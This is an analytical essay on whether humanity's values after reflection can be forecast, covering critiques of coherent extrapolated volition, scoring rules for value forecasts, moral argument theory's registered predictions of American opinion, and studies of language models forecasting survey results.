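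Several recent papers on AI reject CEV as a goal. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) calls it not very useful, and the purest form of the assumption that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help it discover. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV requires solving the whole problem of extrapolation before knowing what is right. It proposes instead that AI systems should always meet a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, whatever idealized people might want. People can check accuracy and competence today, but they can't check the output of CEV.

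Ghenis similarly complains that nobody specifies how to compute idealized values. His own proposal is easier to test in its short-range form, but he doesn't say how to compute what people would think after a century without scarcity either. He would extrapolate from survey trends, but the people surveyed have met none of his four conditions in full.

### Whether the choice of conditions brings values in

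Critics object that anyone who chooses the conditions of reflection is also choosing values. Suppose one forecaster's programme includes testimony from people who survived torture, and another's includes testimony from parents whose children died in a bombing. Each forecaster might think her programme simply gives participants the relevant facts, yet the two programmes could produce opposite results.

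Ghenis accepts the criticism. In Society in Silico he lists some of his assumptions, including that the General Social Survey captures people's values and that post-scarcity conditions matter. He says researchers should make such choices transparent, and that different research programmes could choose differently. Elsewhere he calls the choice of conditions political and asks who should make it and what part people other than AI developers should play. This reply is fair but limited, because publishing a forecaster's reading list doesn't make it neutral. It lets a critic see the list's value judgements and write a different list, which wouldn't be neutral either.

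In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of that person would value. This view gives definite answers only if some way of idealizing people is the right one. Carlsmith thinks none could be, and he considers three ways someone might try to find it.

One way to define the ideal person is by the facts alone, as someone who is fully informed. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with machines whose purpose he can't explain to the ordinary Carlsmith. It isn't obvious that the ordinary Carlsmith should defer to him. The order in which this version learned things might also have affected what he came to value. And he couldn't work out from the facts alone how much weight to give an elegant principle that clashes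 with a strong intuition.

Another option is to use whatever reflection procedure the person favours now. But people are often torn about how to reflect, just as they are torn about what to value. They can also choose badly. Someone might favour a procedure that locks in his present beliefs before he has learned anything, and on this approach that choice couldn't be a mistake.

The remaining option is to use the procedure that the person would favour after idealization. Carlsmith compares this to saying that the best voting procedure is the one the best voting procedure would select. It is also not enough that people approve of a procedure after going through it, since successful brainwashing could leave its victims grateful.

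Carlsmith's example of a hypothetical novel shows how this affects a forecast. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors, but it regularly turns altruists into egoists. People who have read it think it opened their eyes, while altruists who haven't read it think it is brainwashing. He points out that an altruist could accurately predict what the book would do to him and still not know whether careful reflection should include reading it.

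His argument is about what could serve as a standard of value, and a value forecast doesn't need to be one. A forecaster can predict what people would think if they read the novel and what they would think if they didn't, and publish both. But if he is right, "what humanity would value after reflection" doesn't refer to a single quantity until someone specifies the conditions of reflection, such as whether people read the novel.

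The choice of reflection procedure may not matter in some cases. Carlsmith allows that different procedures could agree on a good deal, and he doubts that any plausible idealized version of himself would devote his resources to torturing cats. A forecaster can test whether the choice matters for her question by writing, say, five reasonable specifications of reflection and making a forecast for each. If every forecast is about 0.9, critics have little reason to object to her specification. If the forecasts range from 0.3 to 0.9, the choice of specification matters more than anything else in the forecast, and she shouldn't publish a single number. The test only works if people who disagree with her help write the specifications.

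### What counts as endorsement

A single answer is weak evidence of endorsement, because people may later change their minds. The forecaster could ask participants again three months after the programme and count only those who give the same answer. If 70 per cent vote against torture at the end of the programme, and a tenth of them have changed their minds three months later, 63 per cent have rejected it in this stricter sense. The claim that "at least two-thirds will reject torture", forecast at 0.9, would be true by the first count but false by the stricter one.

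Survey results also depend on how people answer. The General Social Survey moved partly online after the pandemic, and people may be franker on a web page than with an interviewer, so some of the recent change in its results may reflect the new method and not a change in opinion. Forecasters who predict opinion on a given date are better off naming the survey, the question wording and the method in advance.

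Fred's wish to murder Steve raises a harder problem, since he also wishes he didn't have it. He would report the wish if a forecaster asked what he wants, but not if she asked what he would approve of wanting. In a survey about torture, a participant might likewise be ashamed of wanting a captured terrorist to suffer. Yudkowsky would give priority to the shame. Carlsmith asks why it should take priority, since both are just desires the person has. The forecaster doesn't have to settle this disagreement, but her question has to make clear whether she will count what people want or what they would approve of wanting.

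People may also reach a conclusion that their present selves would reject. Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life nobody should claim to act on a friend's volition unless the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, that disagreement should be treated as final. A forecast that the friend would agree after another ten years of argument may be accurate, but it doesn't describe what the friend endorses now.

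### A distribution or a consensus

Ghenis wants to forecast a distribution of values, whereas under Yudkowsky's CEV an AI system would act only where people's extrapolated wishes cohere. In Arbital's example, if nearly everyone would want to avoid being turned into paperclips but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the system should keep people from being turned into paperclips without interfering in the choice of toppings.

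Forecasting CEV would require more than counting people, because CEV also depends on how strongly and clearly they want things. Yudkowsky says that a minor, muddled preference of 60 per cent of humanity might be countered by a strong, unmuddled preference of 10 per cent. A survey that records only yes or no would show the first group as a clear majority. CEV would also require less agreement to rule out a narrow set of bad futures than to steer humanity into a narrow set of good ones. A forecaster would therefore have to predict how much people would agree, how strongly they would feel, and whether they would be for or against something.

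There may be no consensus to forecast. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper about AI and human flourishing, presents CEV as a precursor of its own approach but doesn't assume that human flourishing can be extrapolated to a coherent endpoint. Forecasting a distribution of views has a practical advantage here, because the forecast can still show near-unanimity if the forecaster expects it, whereas someone who has promised to find a consensus may be tempted to blame the method if they don't find one. Arbital's article comes close to this when it says that if extrapolated wishes conflicted everywhere, somebody had probably picked a silly way to extrapolate them.

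Hopster thinks attempts to predict complex social change have a record of hubris, and that people should identify a range of realistic possibilities instead of making a single prediction. A realistic possibility needs some positive support, such as a historical precedent or a known mechanism that could bring it about. This approach would suit someone who wants to guard against the worst outcomes. But a list of possibilities is hard to prove wrong, and readers can't tell from it whether the rejection of torture is likely or only conceivable.

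### Share and probability

Ghenis's "P(humanity values X) = 0.3" could give a share of people or a chance, and the difference matters a good deal. For example, "P(humanity rejects torture) = 0.7" could mean that the forecaster is certain that exactly 70 per cent of people would reject torture after reflection. It could also mean that she sees a 70 per cent chance that nearly everyone would reject it (say 98 per cent) and a 30 per cent chance that almost no one would (say 2 per cent).

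| | Certain 70 per cent share | 70 per cent chance of near-unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a randomly chosen person rejects torture | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Chance that a majority rejects it | 1 | 0.7 |
| Chance that more than 90 per cent reject it | 0 | 0.7 |
| Chance that two randomly chosen people agree | 0.58 | 0.96 |

The two forecasts are almost the same for one randomly chosen person but quite different for humanity as a whole. They would also lead someone to act differently. If she is sure that 70 per cent of people would endorse a value, she knows that a large minority will disagree with whatever she does. If she thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that nearly everyone would endorse it, she will probably please nearly everyone by acting on it, but she could turn out to have misjudged nearly everyone.

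Ghenis distinguishes disagreement among people, which he calls "aleatoric" uncertainty, from the forecaster's own "epistemic" uncertainty, but his notation does not. A clearer format would be "expected share 30 per cent, 90 per cent interval 20 to 40 per cent", where the share represents people's disagreement and the interval represents the forecaster's uncertainty.

A single range isn't always enough either. A forecaster might expect near-unanimity but be unsure of the direction, so she thinks the share will be about 98 or about 2 per cent, and almost certainly nothing in between. If she reports an average of 69 per cent with a wide interval around it, her central estimate is a value she thinks is almost certainly wrong. She should report both outcomes with a probability for each.

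### Scoring a forecast

The simplest measure for forecasts of shares is mean absolute error, the average distance between the forecasts and the results. Suppose someone forecasts that 60, 70 and 40 per cent of people will agree with three statements, and surveys later find 55, 72 and 50 per cent. The errors are 5, 2 and 10 percentage points, so the mean absolute error is 17 divided by 3, or about 5.7 points.

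To measure whether she knew how wrong she might be, we also need interval coverage, which is the proportion of results that fall inside the ranges she gave. If she gives twenty 90 per cent intervals, about eighteen should contain the result. If only ten do, she was overconfident. Coverage is easy to inflate, since an interval from 0 to 100 per cent always contains the result, so a good forecaster's intervals are narrow as well as reliable.

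Yes-or-no questions, such as whether a majority will reject torture, need a different measure. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If she gave 0.9 and the event happened, she scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. If it didn't happen, she scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. That is a heavy penalty for misplaced confidence, since someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

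The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event has probability q, a forecaster who says p will score (p − q)² + q(1 − q) on average. She can't change q(1 − q), and she minimizes (p − q)² by saying q. If the true chance is 0.9, she can expect a score of 0.09 if she says 0.9, 0.10 if she exaggerates to 1, and 0.13 if she hedges at 0.7. Statisticians call a scoring rule like this "proper" because forecasters expect the best score, here the lowest, when they report the probability they actually believe.

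Someone who gives ten events a probability of 0.9 and sees nine of them happen will have an average Brier score of 0.09, even though she scored 0.81 on the one that didn't. If only five happen, her average is 0.41, and she would have done better to say 0.5 every time. So a forecaster needs many questions with known answers before anyone can judge her, and we have no known answers about what humanity would endorse after a century of reflection.

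### Forecasts that no result can settle

Ghenis advises forecasters to condition on scenarios rather than dates, for example by predicting values given abundance and democratic deliberation instead of values in 2050. He says this separates the question from political events that nobody can foresee. He has a point, since a forecaster who wants to know what people would think after calm discussion shouldn't have to guess whether a 2050 survey will follow a war.

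But a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition is met. The forecasting website Metaculus runs pairs of conditional questions, and its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* gives an example. Forecasters put the chance of a decline in the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at 56 per cent if the search engine Bing reached a 5 per cent market share and at 44 per cent if it didn't. In the example, Bing falls short, so Metaculus scores only the 44 per cent forecast. If the world never reaches Ghenis's four conditions, none of his scenario forecasts can be scored.

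A forecaster could also use a scenario to dismiss contrary evidence. When the General Social Survey recorded a fall in acceptance of same-sex relations in 2024, Ghenis argued that short-term fluctuations are largely irrelevant to his long-term question. He may be right about this case. But every society so far has had some scarcity, misinformation and manipulation, so a forecaster could excuse any failed prediction in the same way. Ghenis's advice is useful for deciding what to ask, but forecasters still need predictions with dates to find out whether anyone can answer it.

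Forecasters can use proxy questions, which will be answered soon and bear on a long-range question that won't be. For the forecast that humanity would reject torture after reflection, a proxy might be whether a random panel of 500 people will become more opposed to torture over a month of study and discussion. Suppose a forecaster gives the long-range claim a probability of 0.8. She would raise this to 0.85 if the panel moved against torture and lower it to 0.6 if it didn't, and she puts the chance that the panel will move against torture at 0.8. These numbers are consistent, since 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.8. If no result from the panel would change her estimate, the panel would be a useless proxy.

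We can score her forecast about the panel against the panel's result, but not her judgement that the result should move the long-range estimate to 0.85 or 0.6. If that judgement is wrong, a good record on proxies is worth little. For example, Ghenis uses differences between income groups as a proxy. He finds that richer Americans hold more liberal values than poorer ones, with a gap of 24 percentage points, and treats this as a hint of what would happen if everyone became richer. But he acknowledges that education or city life might explain the gap instead, in which case making everyone richer might barely change their values.

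Another approach is to score forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' predictions, as Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) did in *Reciprocal Scoring*. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if each group of forecasters expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the obvious one for them all to give. In the first study, which used questions with known answers, forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those scored on the real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, calls the results very promising but leaves open whether they would hold outside that set-up. It adds that the second study, whose outcome nobody could observe, only demonstrates how the method would work in practice.

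I would not expect a method that rewards agreement to correct a bias that all the forecasters share.

Under reciprocal scoring, forecasters who all find torture abhorrent can each safely predict that the others will say 0.95, and they will score well whether or not humanity would agree with them. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends the method for long-range scenarios but acknowledges that the gains in information may be modest and limited to the next one to five years, whereas Ghenis's projection runs for a century.

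A published value forecast could also change the values it predicts. People who read that humanity will come to reject torture may become more willing to reject it now, and an AI system that aims for the predicted values could help bring them about. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) finds that when forecasts influence their own outcomes, scoring rules that are proper in the usual setting can't be relied on to reward accuracy. A forecaster might score well by announcing whichever prediction is most likely to fulfil itself. In tests of a forecasting method, the simplest precaution is to keep the forecast sealed until the survey is over.

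## Forecasts of moral opinion checked against later surveys

In 2021, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson registered forecasts of American opinion on 102 moral issues before the General Social Survey published the answers. Their 2022 paper, *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, reports the forecasts and the first results. They derived the forecasts from a theory of why moral opinion changes, whereas Ghenis gives a language model a series of past survey results and asks for the next one. Both methods produce dated forecasts, so researchers can check them against later surveys.

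### Why some opinions spread

Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling developed moral argument theory to explain long-running changes in moral opinion. They assume that people hear arguments for different opinions in daily life and occasionally change their minds. Arguments from harm, fairness and liberty carry weight with nearly everyone, while arguments from loyalty, authority and purity carry weight mainly with conservatives. The side of an issue that people can better defend with harm, fairness and liberty has the argument advantage. For example, people who accept gay marriage usually appeal to fairness and liberty, and people who oppose it usually appeal to purity and authority, so acceptance has the advantage.

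Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives are each evenly split on gay marriage, and everyone hears an argument from a random person. Of the 50 liberals who oppose it, about 25 hear an argument in favour, and if 40 per cent of those are persuaded, 10 switch. About 25 of the liberals who accept it hear an argument against, but these arguments appeal to purity, which doesn't persuade liberals much, so perhaps 5 switch. Acceptance among liberals rises from 50 to 55. Conservatives find both kinds of argument equally persuasive, so 10 switch each way and acceptance among them stays at 50.

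In the next round, though, conservatives hear slightly more arguments in favour than against, because there are now more supporters around. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, give the formula for this:

change in c = d × s × q × (l − c)

The shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion are l and c, and q is the proportion of liberals in the population. The chance of hearing an argument in a given round is d, and s is the chance that an argument for the other side persuades a conservative who hears it. In the example, the change is 1 × 0.4 × 0.5 × (0.55 − 0.50) = 0.01, so one more conservative comes to accept gay marriage. Conservative opinion therefore lags behind liberal opinion, and opinion moves faster when the argument advantage is larger or there are more liberals.

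Many psychologists think moral judgements come mostly from intuition. This is compatible with the theory, which requires only that arguments occasionally change people's minds. A more direct worry is that experiments have given mixed results on whether these kinds of argument persuade liberals and conservatives as the theory assumes.

### From an argument advantage to a forecast

To measure an argument advantage, researchers ask people a yes-or-no question, such as whether they favour the death penalty for murder. Each participant then gets a list of general arguments, such as "someone acts unfairly", and ticks the ones that support her answer, then the ones she would expect her opponents to use. For each argument from harm, fairness or liberty, the researchers take the proportion of participants who ticked it for one side and subtract the proportion who ticked it for the other. If 60 per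 cent ticked "someone acts unfairly" for abolishing the death penalty and 20 per cent for keeping it, the difference is 0.4 in favour of abolition. The argument advantage is the average of these differences and can range from −1 to 1.

The score is about the same whether researchers ask supporters or opponents, men or women, young people or old. If people simply credited their own side with the better arguments, the score would just measure which side is popular.

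Strimling and colleagues turn the score into a forecast with logits. If y is the share of people who hold an opinion, then logit(y) = ln(y / (1 − y)). A share of 50 per cent has a logit of 0, and a share of 73 per cent has a logit of about 1. Working in logits keeps every forecast between 0 and 100 per cent, and it means that the same push moves fewer people when an opinion is already close to unanimous. The forecast is:

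logit(future share) = logit(present share) + (α + β × AA) × τ

AA is the argument advantage and τ is the number of time steps. The quantity in brackets is the drift, the amount the logit changes at each step. The researchers estimate α and β by comparing past trends with argument advantages across many issues. Using survey data up to 2010, they get α = 0.01 and β = 0.23.

Attitudes to same-sex relations illustrate the calculation. In 2010, 519 of the 1,223 people who chose one of the four main answers to the General Social Survey's question about sex between two adults of the same sex (*homosex*) said it was "not wrong at all". That is 42.4 per cent, or a logit of −0.305. The 2025 study, which used a slightly different procedure, puts the argument advantage of accepting such relations at 0.53. The drift is therefore 0.01 + 0.23 × 0.53 = 0.132 per step.

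The equations use a "time unit" of unspecified length. If each step is one year, the eight steps from 2010 to 2018 raise the logit to 0.75, for a forecast of 68 per cent. If each step is two years, the usual interval between surveys, four steps raise it to 0.22, for a forecast of 55.5 per cent. The 2018 survey found 56.6 per cent, so the step is almost certainly two years. Two-year steps also fit the worldwide data, in which acceptance of homosexuality rises by about 0.65 logits per decade, since five steps of 0.132 come to 0.66.

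### How well the forecasts did

The researchers first tested how well their method would have predicted 2018 opinion on 63 issues from earlier surveys. They compared it with two simpler methods, one that continues each issue's past trend and one that predicts no change. They measured error by mean squared deviation, the average of the squared errors in percentage points, so lower is better. The last row of the table gives the result of the registered forecasts.

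| Last survey used | Year forecast | Number of opinions | Argument advantage | Past trend | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2018 | 63 | 19.9 | 27.8 | 44.9 |
| 2012 | 2018 | 63 | 25.1 | 27.8 | 44.7 |
| 2014 | 2018 | 63 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 22.9 |
| 2016 | 2018 | 63 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| 2018 | 2021 | 60 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 32.7 |

The square root of each figure gives a typical error. For the forecasts from 2010, this is about 4.5 points using argument advantage, 5.3 using past trends and 6.7 assuming no change. So argument advantage predicted better than both alternatives over eight years, but over two years its accuracy could not be distinguished from that of past trends.

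These were not quite forecasts. Nobody could have made them in 2010, because the argument advantages come mostly from a study published in 2021. If the arguments people associate with each side have changed along with opinion, the later scores could contain information about the outcome. The 2025 study acknowledges that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over time.

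The registered forecasts don't have this problem. The researchers measured argument advantages for the 27 issues that had not yet been measured, surveying about 100 Americans on each, and published predictions for every second year from 2020 to 2030. They said in advance that they would count the theory as successful if its predictions for 2020 were more accurate than a prediction of no change.

The pandemic then delayed the survey, which ran from December 2020 to May 2021. It also replaced home interviews with a web questionnaire that people were invited to by post, and the response rate fell from 60 to 17 per cent. The researchers made their predicted changes 50 per cent larger, to cover three years instead of two, and compared them with the new data on 60 issues.

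The researchers narrowly met their own criterion for success. Their theory's typical error was about 5.4 points, compared with 5.7 for predicting no change, and it did no better than continuing past trends. It predicted the right direction for 68 per cent of the issues, compared with 60 per cent for trends and 50 per cent for guessing. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the 60 issues were independent, because many are closely related and the researchers sort them into only 21 themes. If all the opinions within a theme rose or fell together, 68 per cent would amount to about 14 right guesses out of 21, which coin tosses would equal or beat about one time in ten.

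Recent events were an obvious explanation for the biggest errors. In 2020 a policeman murdered George Floyd and protests followed across the country, and in January 2021, while the new survey was under way, a mob attacked the Capitol. On free speech for people who advocate a military takeover, the theory's forecast was worse than a forecast of no change (160.8 against 128.2). When the researchers removed 14 items connected with these events, the theory's mean squared deviation fell to 15.7, against 18.3 for trends and 21.3 for no change, and it predicted the direction of change correctly 76 per cent of the time.

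The researchers acknowledge that they did not plan this analysis beforehand. The analysis is reasonable evidence that the theory describes a slow pressure on opinion that events can temporarily overwhelm. But a forecaster in 2018 could not have known which 14 items to leave out, so 29.7 is the fair score. The forecasts for 2022 to 2030 are a better test, because the researchers expected their advantage over trends to become visible only from 2022. The survey has since collected data for 2022 and 2024, so anyone can check the forecasts for those years.

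### A test in 94 societies

Americans might be unusual, so in the 2025 study Strimling and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They took 33 moral issues from two international survey programmes that have repeated their questions since the 1980s, and estimated how fast opinion on each had moved across 94 societies. They then measured the argument advantages by surveying 965 people in the United States and Greece. The two countries' scores were nearly identical.

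Opinion generally moved towards the side with the argument advantage. In the preregistered analysis, the correlation between argument advantage and the rate of change was 0.87 for ten issues from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, and 0.54 for fifteen issues from the International Social Survey Programme. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none. Across all 33 issues, the correlation was 0.63. Arguments from loyalty, authority and purity gave the opposite result, with a correlation of −0.65. Opinion also moved faster in societies where people rely more on harm, fairness and liberty, as the theory predicts.

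The clearest miss was on the view that immigrants should have the same rights as citizens, which lost support despite having one of the largest argument advantages in the study (0.47). In the fuller data set, the view that parents can be justified in beating their children gained some support, even though its argument advantage was −0.28. A forecaster can therefore be badly wrong about a single issue, such as torture, even if argument advantage is strongly linked to opinion change across many issues.

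This study also explains changes that had already happened. The researchers knew roughly how attitudes to homosexuality and divorce had moved before they measured the arguments. Registering the analysis limited their freedom to choose a flattering method, but did not make the study a forecast. The American forecasts are the only ones in this line of work that the researchers published before the results.

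### Ghenis's experiment

Ghenis tested whether a language model could forecast opinion without a theory. In his largest test, he gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model, General Social Survey results up to 2010 and asked it to predict the 2024 figures. On 16 questions, its average error was 6.4 percentage points, compared with 9.2 for predicting no change. The model mostly underestimated how much opinion would change. For example, support for legal abortion for any reason rose from 44 to 60 per cent, but the model predicted 46.

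His paper compares this result only with a forecast of no change. Strimling and colleagues found that continuing past trends usually beats that forecast by a good margin over long periods, so we can't tell from these figures whether the language model improved on simple trend extrapolation.

Ghenis acknowledges that the model may also have been trained on some of the answers, because its training data run to September 2021 and could include the survey results for 2012 to 2018. His figures suggest that it made little use of them. In 2018, 56 per cent of Americans thought the country spent too little on improving conditions for black people, but the model forecast only 37 per cent for 2024. For the five questions whose 2018 results he also reports, repeating the 2018 figure would have given an average error of 4.6 points, compared with the model's 9.8.

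The paper reports that the model got the direction of change right for 15 of the 16 questions, but the results table marks two as wrong. On the death penalty, opposition rose from 32 to 40 per cent, while the model predicted a fall to 30. The other is the share of people who call themselves liberal, which was 29 per cent in both years after rounding, so there was little or no change to predict. The count is therefore 14 out of 16, or 14 out of 15 without the liberal question. The paper's list of questions also has 17 entries, although its heading says 16, and acceptance of same-sex relations is missing from the results. Including it would not change the average error much, but it is the question Ghenis had the most trouble with elsewhere.

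He calls his test of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, the clean one because the model's training data end in October 2023, before the survey collected its 2024 answers between April and December. GPT-4o forecast that 69 per cent of Americans would say same-sex relations are not wrong at all, with a 90 per cent interval from 66 to 72, but the survey found 54.7 per cent. It also forecast 73 per cent support for legal marijuana (70 to 76), but the survey found 68.5 per cent. Both results fell below the model's 90 per cent intervals.

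For same-sex relations, a forecast of no change from 2021 would have been 62 per cent, with roughly half the error. Ghenis told the model to imagine it was 2021 and gave it figures only up to that year. The 2022 figure, published in May 2023, already showed that the rise had stopped.

Society in Silico reports a wider test, in which GPT-4o forecast answers to 17 questions from 2021 to 2024 with an average error of 4.8 points. Linear extrapolation had an error of 7.2 points, 1.5 times as large. Ghenis describes the model as 2.2 times better than extrapolation, but that figure compares it with the historical mean, which had an error of 10.6 points. The historical mean is a very weak baseline for an opinion that has been rising for decades, because it includes the years when few people held it.

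The chapter doesn't report the error of a forecast that assumes no change, which may be the hardest method to beat over only three years. The paper includes the 2021 and 2024 results for six of the questions, and repeating the 2021 results would have given an average error of about 3.3 points on them. Six questions are too few to show that this method would have won overall, but they are enough to make the comparison worth doing before concluding that the model understands how values change.

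Ghenis also found that GPT-4o was overconfident, since its 80 per cent intervals contained only 59 per cent of the results. He corrected this by making the intervals 21 per cent wider. He chose that figure to fit the 2024 results, so the same results can't show that the correction works. To test it, he would need to apply the same correction to forecasts of a later survey and count how many results fall inside the intervals.

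The corrected intervals look especially doubtful over longer periods. His forecast of support for legal marijuana in 2050 runs from 57 to 103 per cent. Working in logits would have kept the upper bound below 100. In the chapter, the interval for acceptance of same-sex relations is 26 points wide for 2030 but only 22 for 2100. A forecaster should not be more certain about 2100 than about 2030 unless she has good reason to think that opinion will settle down.

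### The fall in acceptance of same-sex relations

According to Society in Silico, acceptance of same-sex relations reached 72 per cent in 2022 and then fell by 17 points. Ghenis's paper gives 61 per cent for 2022, and the General Social Survey counts match the paper's figure. That year, 1,377 of the 2,249 people who chose one of the four main answers said "not wrong at all", which is 61.2 per cent. Including those who said "wrong only sometimes" would raise the figure only to 67.7 per cent. These counts are unweighted, but weighting is unlikely to add 10 points. Acceptance therefore fell by 6 or 7 points between 2022 and 2024, less than half the fall given in Society in Silico.

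The 7-point fall is still much larger than earlier dips in the series. Ghenis describes it as noise around a trend that has risen for 48 years, and compares it with a dip from 14 to 13 per cent in 1990. But fewer than 900 people answered the question in 1990, so a one-point change was little evidence of a real shift in opinion. More than 2,600 answered in 2021, and even if only 1,500 did in 2024, chance alone would typically produce a difference of 1 or 2 points between those two surveys.

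Ghenis also suggests that part of the fall may come from the change to web questionnaires, where people may be franker. But acceptance was the highest ever recorded in 2021, the year the survey abandoned its usual interviews. It fell between 2022 and 2024, and by his description people answered mainly on the web in both years. The new method makes it hard to compare 2018 with 2024, but it does little to explain a drop between two surveys that used roughly the same method.

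Gallup also found a similar fall, using a different question. Its *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of Americans considered gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable in 2022. The figure dropped to 64 per cent in 2023, stayed near there, and was 62 per cent in May 2026, the lowest since 2016. Support for same-sex marriage fell more slowly, from 71 to 65 per cent. Ghenis had attributed the 2024 result partly to an unusually polarized election year, but the drop in Gallup's polling came a year before the election and had not reversed eighteen months after it.

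I think the fall is real, but nobody yet knows whether it will last. It covers only four years of a series that goes back half a century, and acceptance is still far higher than it was in 2000. The two surveys also differ on who changed their minds. In Gallup's data, acceptance fell by 21 points among Republicans and hardly at all among Democrats, which suggests a partisan reaction that might fade. In the General Social Survey, it fell by 7 points among Republicans, 5 among Democrats, and 10 among people under 30. If young people are becoming less accepting, forecasters can't rely on them to restore the trend as they replace their elders.

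This result is also hard to explain with moral argument theory. *How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions?* describes the theory as an attempt to explain why moral opinion tends to become more liberal, and homosexuality has the largest argument advantage of any issue in the 2025 study. Starting from the 2018 survey, with the researchers' updated values of α = 0.00 and β = 0.24, the formula gives 61 per cent for 2021, within a point of the result, and 66 per cent for 2024, 11 points too high. The theory's defenders can say that political events have temporarily moved opinion away from the predicted trend. But the same formula gives 74 per cent for 2030, and if acceptance is still around 60 per cent by then, that defence will be hard to maintain.

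Ghenis replied that short-term fluctuations hardly matter to his long-term question. That may be a good reason not to revise a long-range forecast much, but it doesn't defend the method, because the test he designed was whether a language model could predict the next survey.

### Language models and change in other countries

More recent work suggests that GPT-4o's mistake was typical of language models. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four current models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, how people in 40 countries had answered ten items from the World Values Survey in particular years. They used the answers to place each country on a map whose axes run from traditional to secular values and from concern with survival to concern with self-expression.

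The models put most countries close to their latest surveyed positions, but they were much worse at describing how the countries had got there. In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically reproduced between 45 and 68 per cent of the movement. Six countries, including India, Japan and Zimbabwe, had clearly changed direction, and the four models reproduced these reversals in only 4 of 24 cases. Since the models missed most reversals in surveys that were already public, it is not very surprising that an older model failed to predict one that had not happened yet.

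*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, October 2026), a benchmark, reports similar results for individual questions. It contains 10,360 cases in which a survey asked the same question in the same country in two different years between 1985 and 2022. In Bangladesh, for example, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70 per cent in 1996 to 39 per cent in 2018. The researchers asked six models to estimate the share of people giving each answer in each year, then measured how far the answers moved along the scale in the surveys and in the models' estimates.

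All six models underestimated the size of the changes, and the shortfall grew as the real change got larger. Where opinion had shifted noticeably, both of a model's answers resembled the same year in 80 to 87 per cent of cases, as if opinion had not changed. For large shifts in attitudes to family and personal life, the models got the direction right 82 to 94 per cent of the time. For democracy and social inequality, they were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Attitudes to torture may be more like the political questions than the family ones, so good results on divorce would be weak evidence that a model can forecast attitudes to torture.

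Models might do better with training. In February 2026, Pi, Miao and colleagues, mainly at Wuhan University, tried this in *Beyond Static Snapshots*. They trained small models on how the most common answers had changed between two waves of the World Values Survey within groups in China and the United States, such as middle-aged American women with higher education and medium incomes. They then gave the models each group's answers from about 2011 and asked for those from 2017 or 2018. In one version, they also supplied major events from the years in between.

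For Chinese groups, one model scored 60 out of 100 when it was given only a description of the people. It scored 71 after it was trained and given their earlier answer, and 82 when the events were added. But the 60 is a weak comparison, because that version didn't have the earlier answers. The obvious baseline is to repeat each group's previous answer, and Pi and colleagues don't report how well that would have done.

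Always repeating the old answer might have done very well. Saha and colleagues found that the most common answer stayed the same in 68 per cent of the cases where opinion had shifted and in about 91 per cent of the cases where it had not, so this strategy would have been right about 74 per cent of the time overall. Their figures concern whole countries, usually over longer periods, so this is only a rough guide. Still, a score of 71 is much less impressive beside 74 than beside 60. The extra improvement from adding events is more interesting, although these models were built after 2018 and may have been trained on information about what happened next.

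All three studies test models on surveys that were finished before the research began. Such tests can reveal weaknesses, since a model that can't describe a known change probably can't predict an unknown one. Success would be harder to interpret, because a model can reproduce past results from its training data.

An earlier project tried to cover a much longer period. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 18 language models on texts from the thirteenth century to the twenty-first, two for each century, to represent people of the time. One of their challenges, PG-Predict, rewards an AI system for anticipating the values of later centuries. Extending the latest change in a straight line always did worse than at least one of two alternatives, which were keeping up with each century as it came and using a more elaborate extrapolation. Qiu and colleagues call their results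 exploratory and acknowledge that their historical models had only a limited ability to reflect how values had changed. No opinion polls exist for most of these centuries to check the models against, and the people who left texts behind were not a random sample.

### From survey dates to reflection

Ghenis suggests that long-range projections may be more reliable than short-range ones, because the accidents of particular years cancel out. The American results give this idea some support. Compared with assuming no change, forecasts based on argument advantage had a mean squared deviation about a quarter lower at two years and more than half lower at eight. But their typical error still grew from about 2.5 points to 4.5, and their relative advantage increased only because the error from assuming no change grew faster. Eight years is also much shorter than the time left until 2100, and nobody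 has a record of successful forecasts over anything like that span.

Every test described here uses survey answers from a particular year, given by people who had not first gone through a process of reflection. Even a perfect record on these tests would not show that a forecaster could predict what people would think after reflection. A forecaster could do well on the next survey by accounting for generational replacement, party politics and popular television, without knowing anything about how careful thought affects moral opinion.

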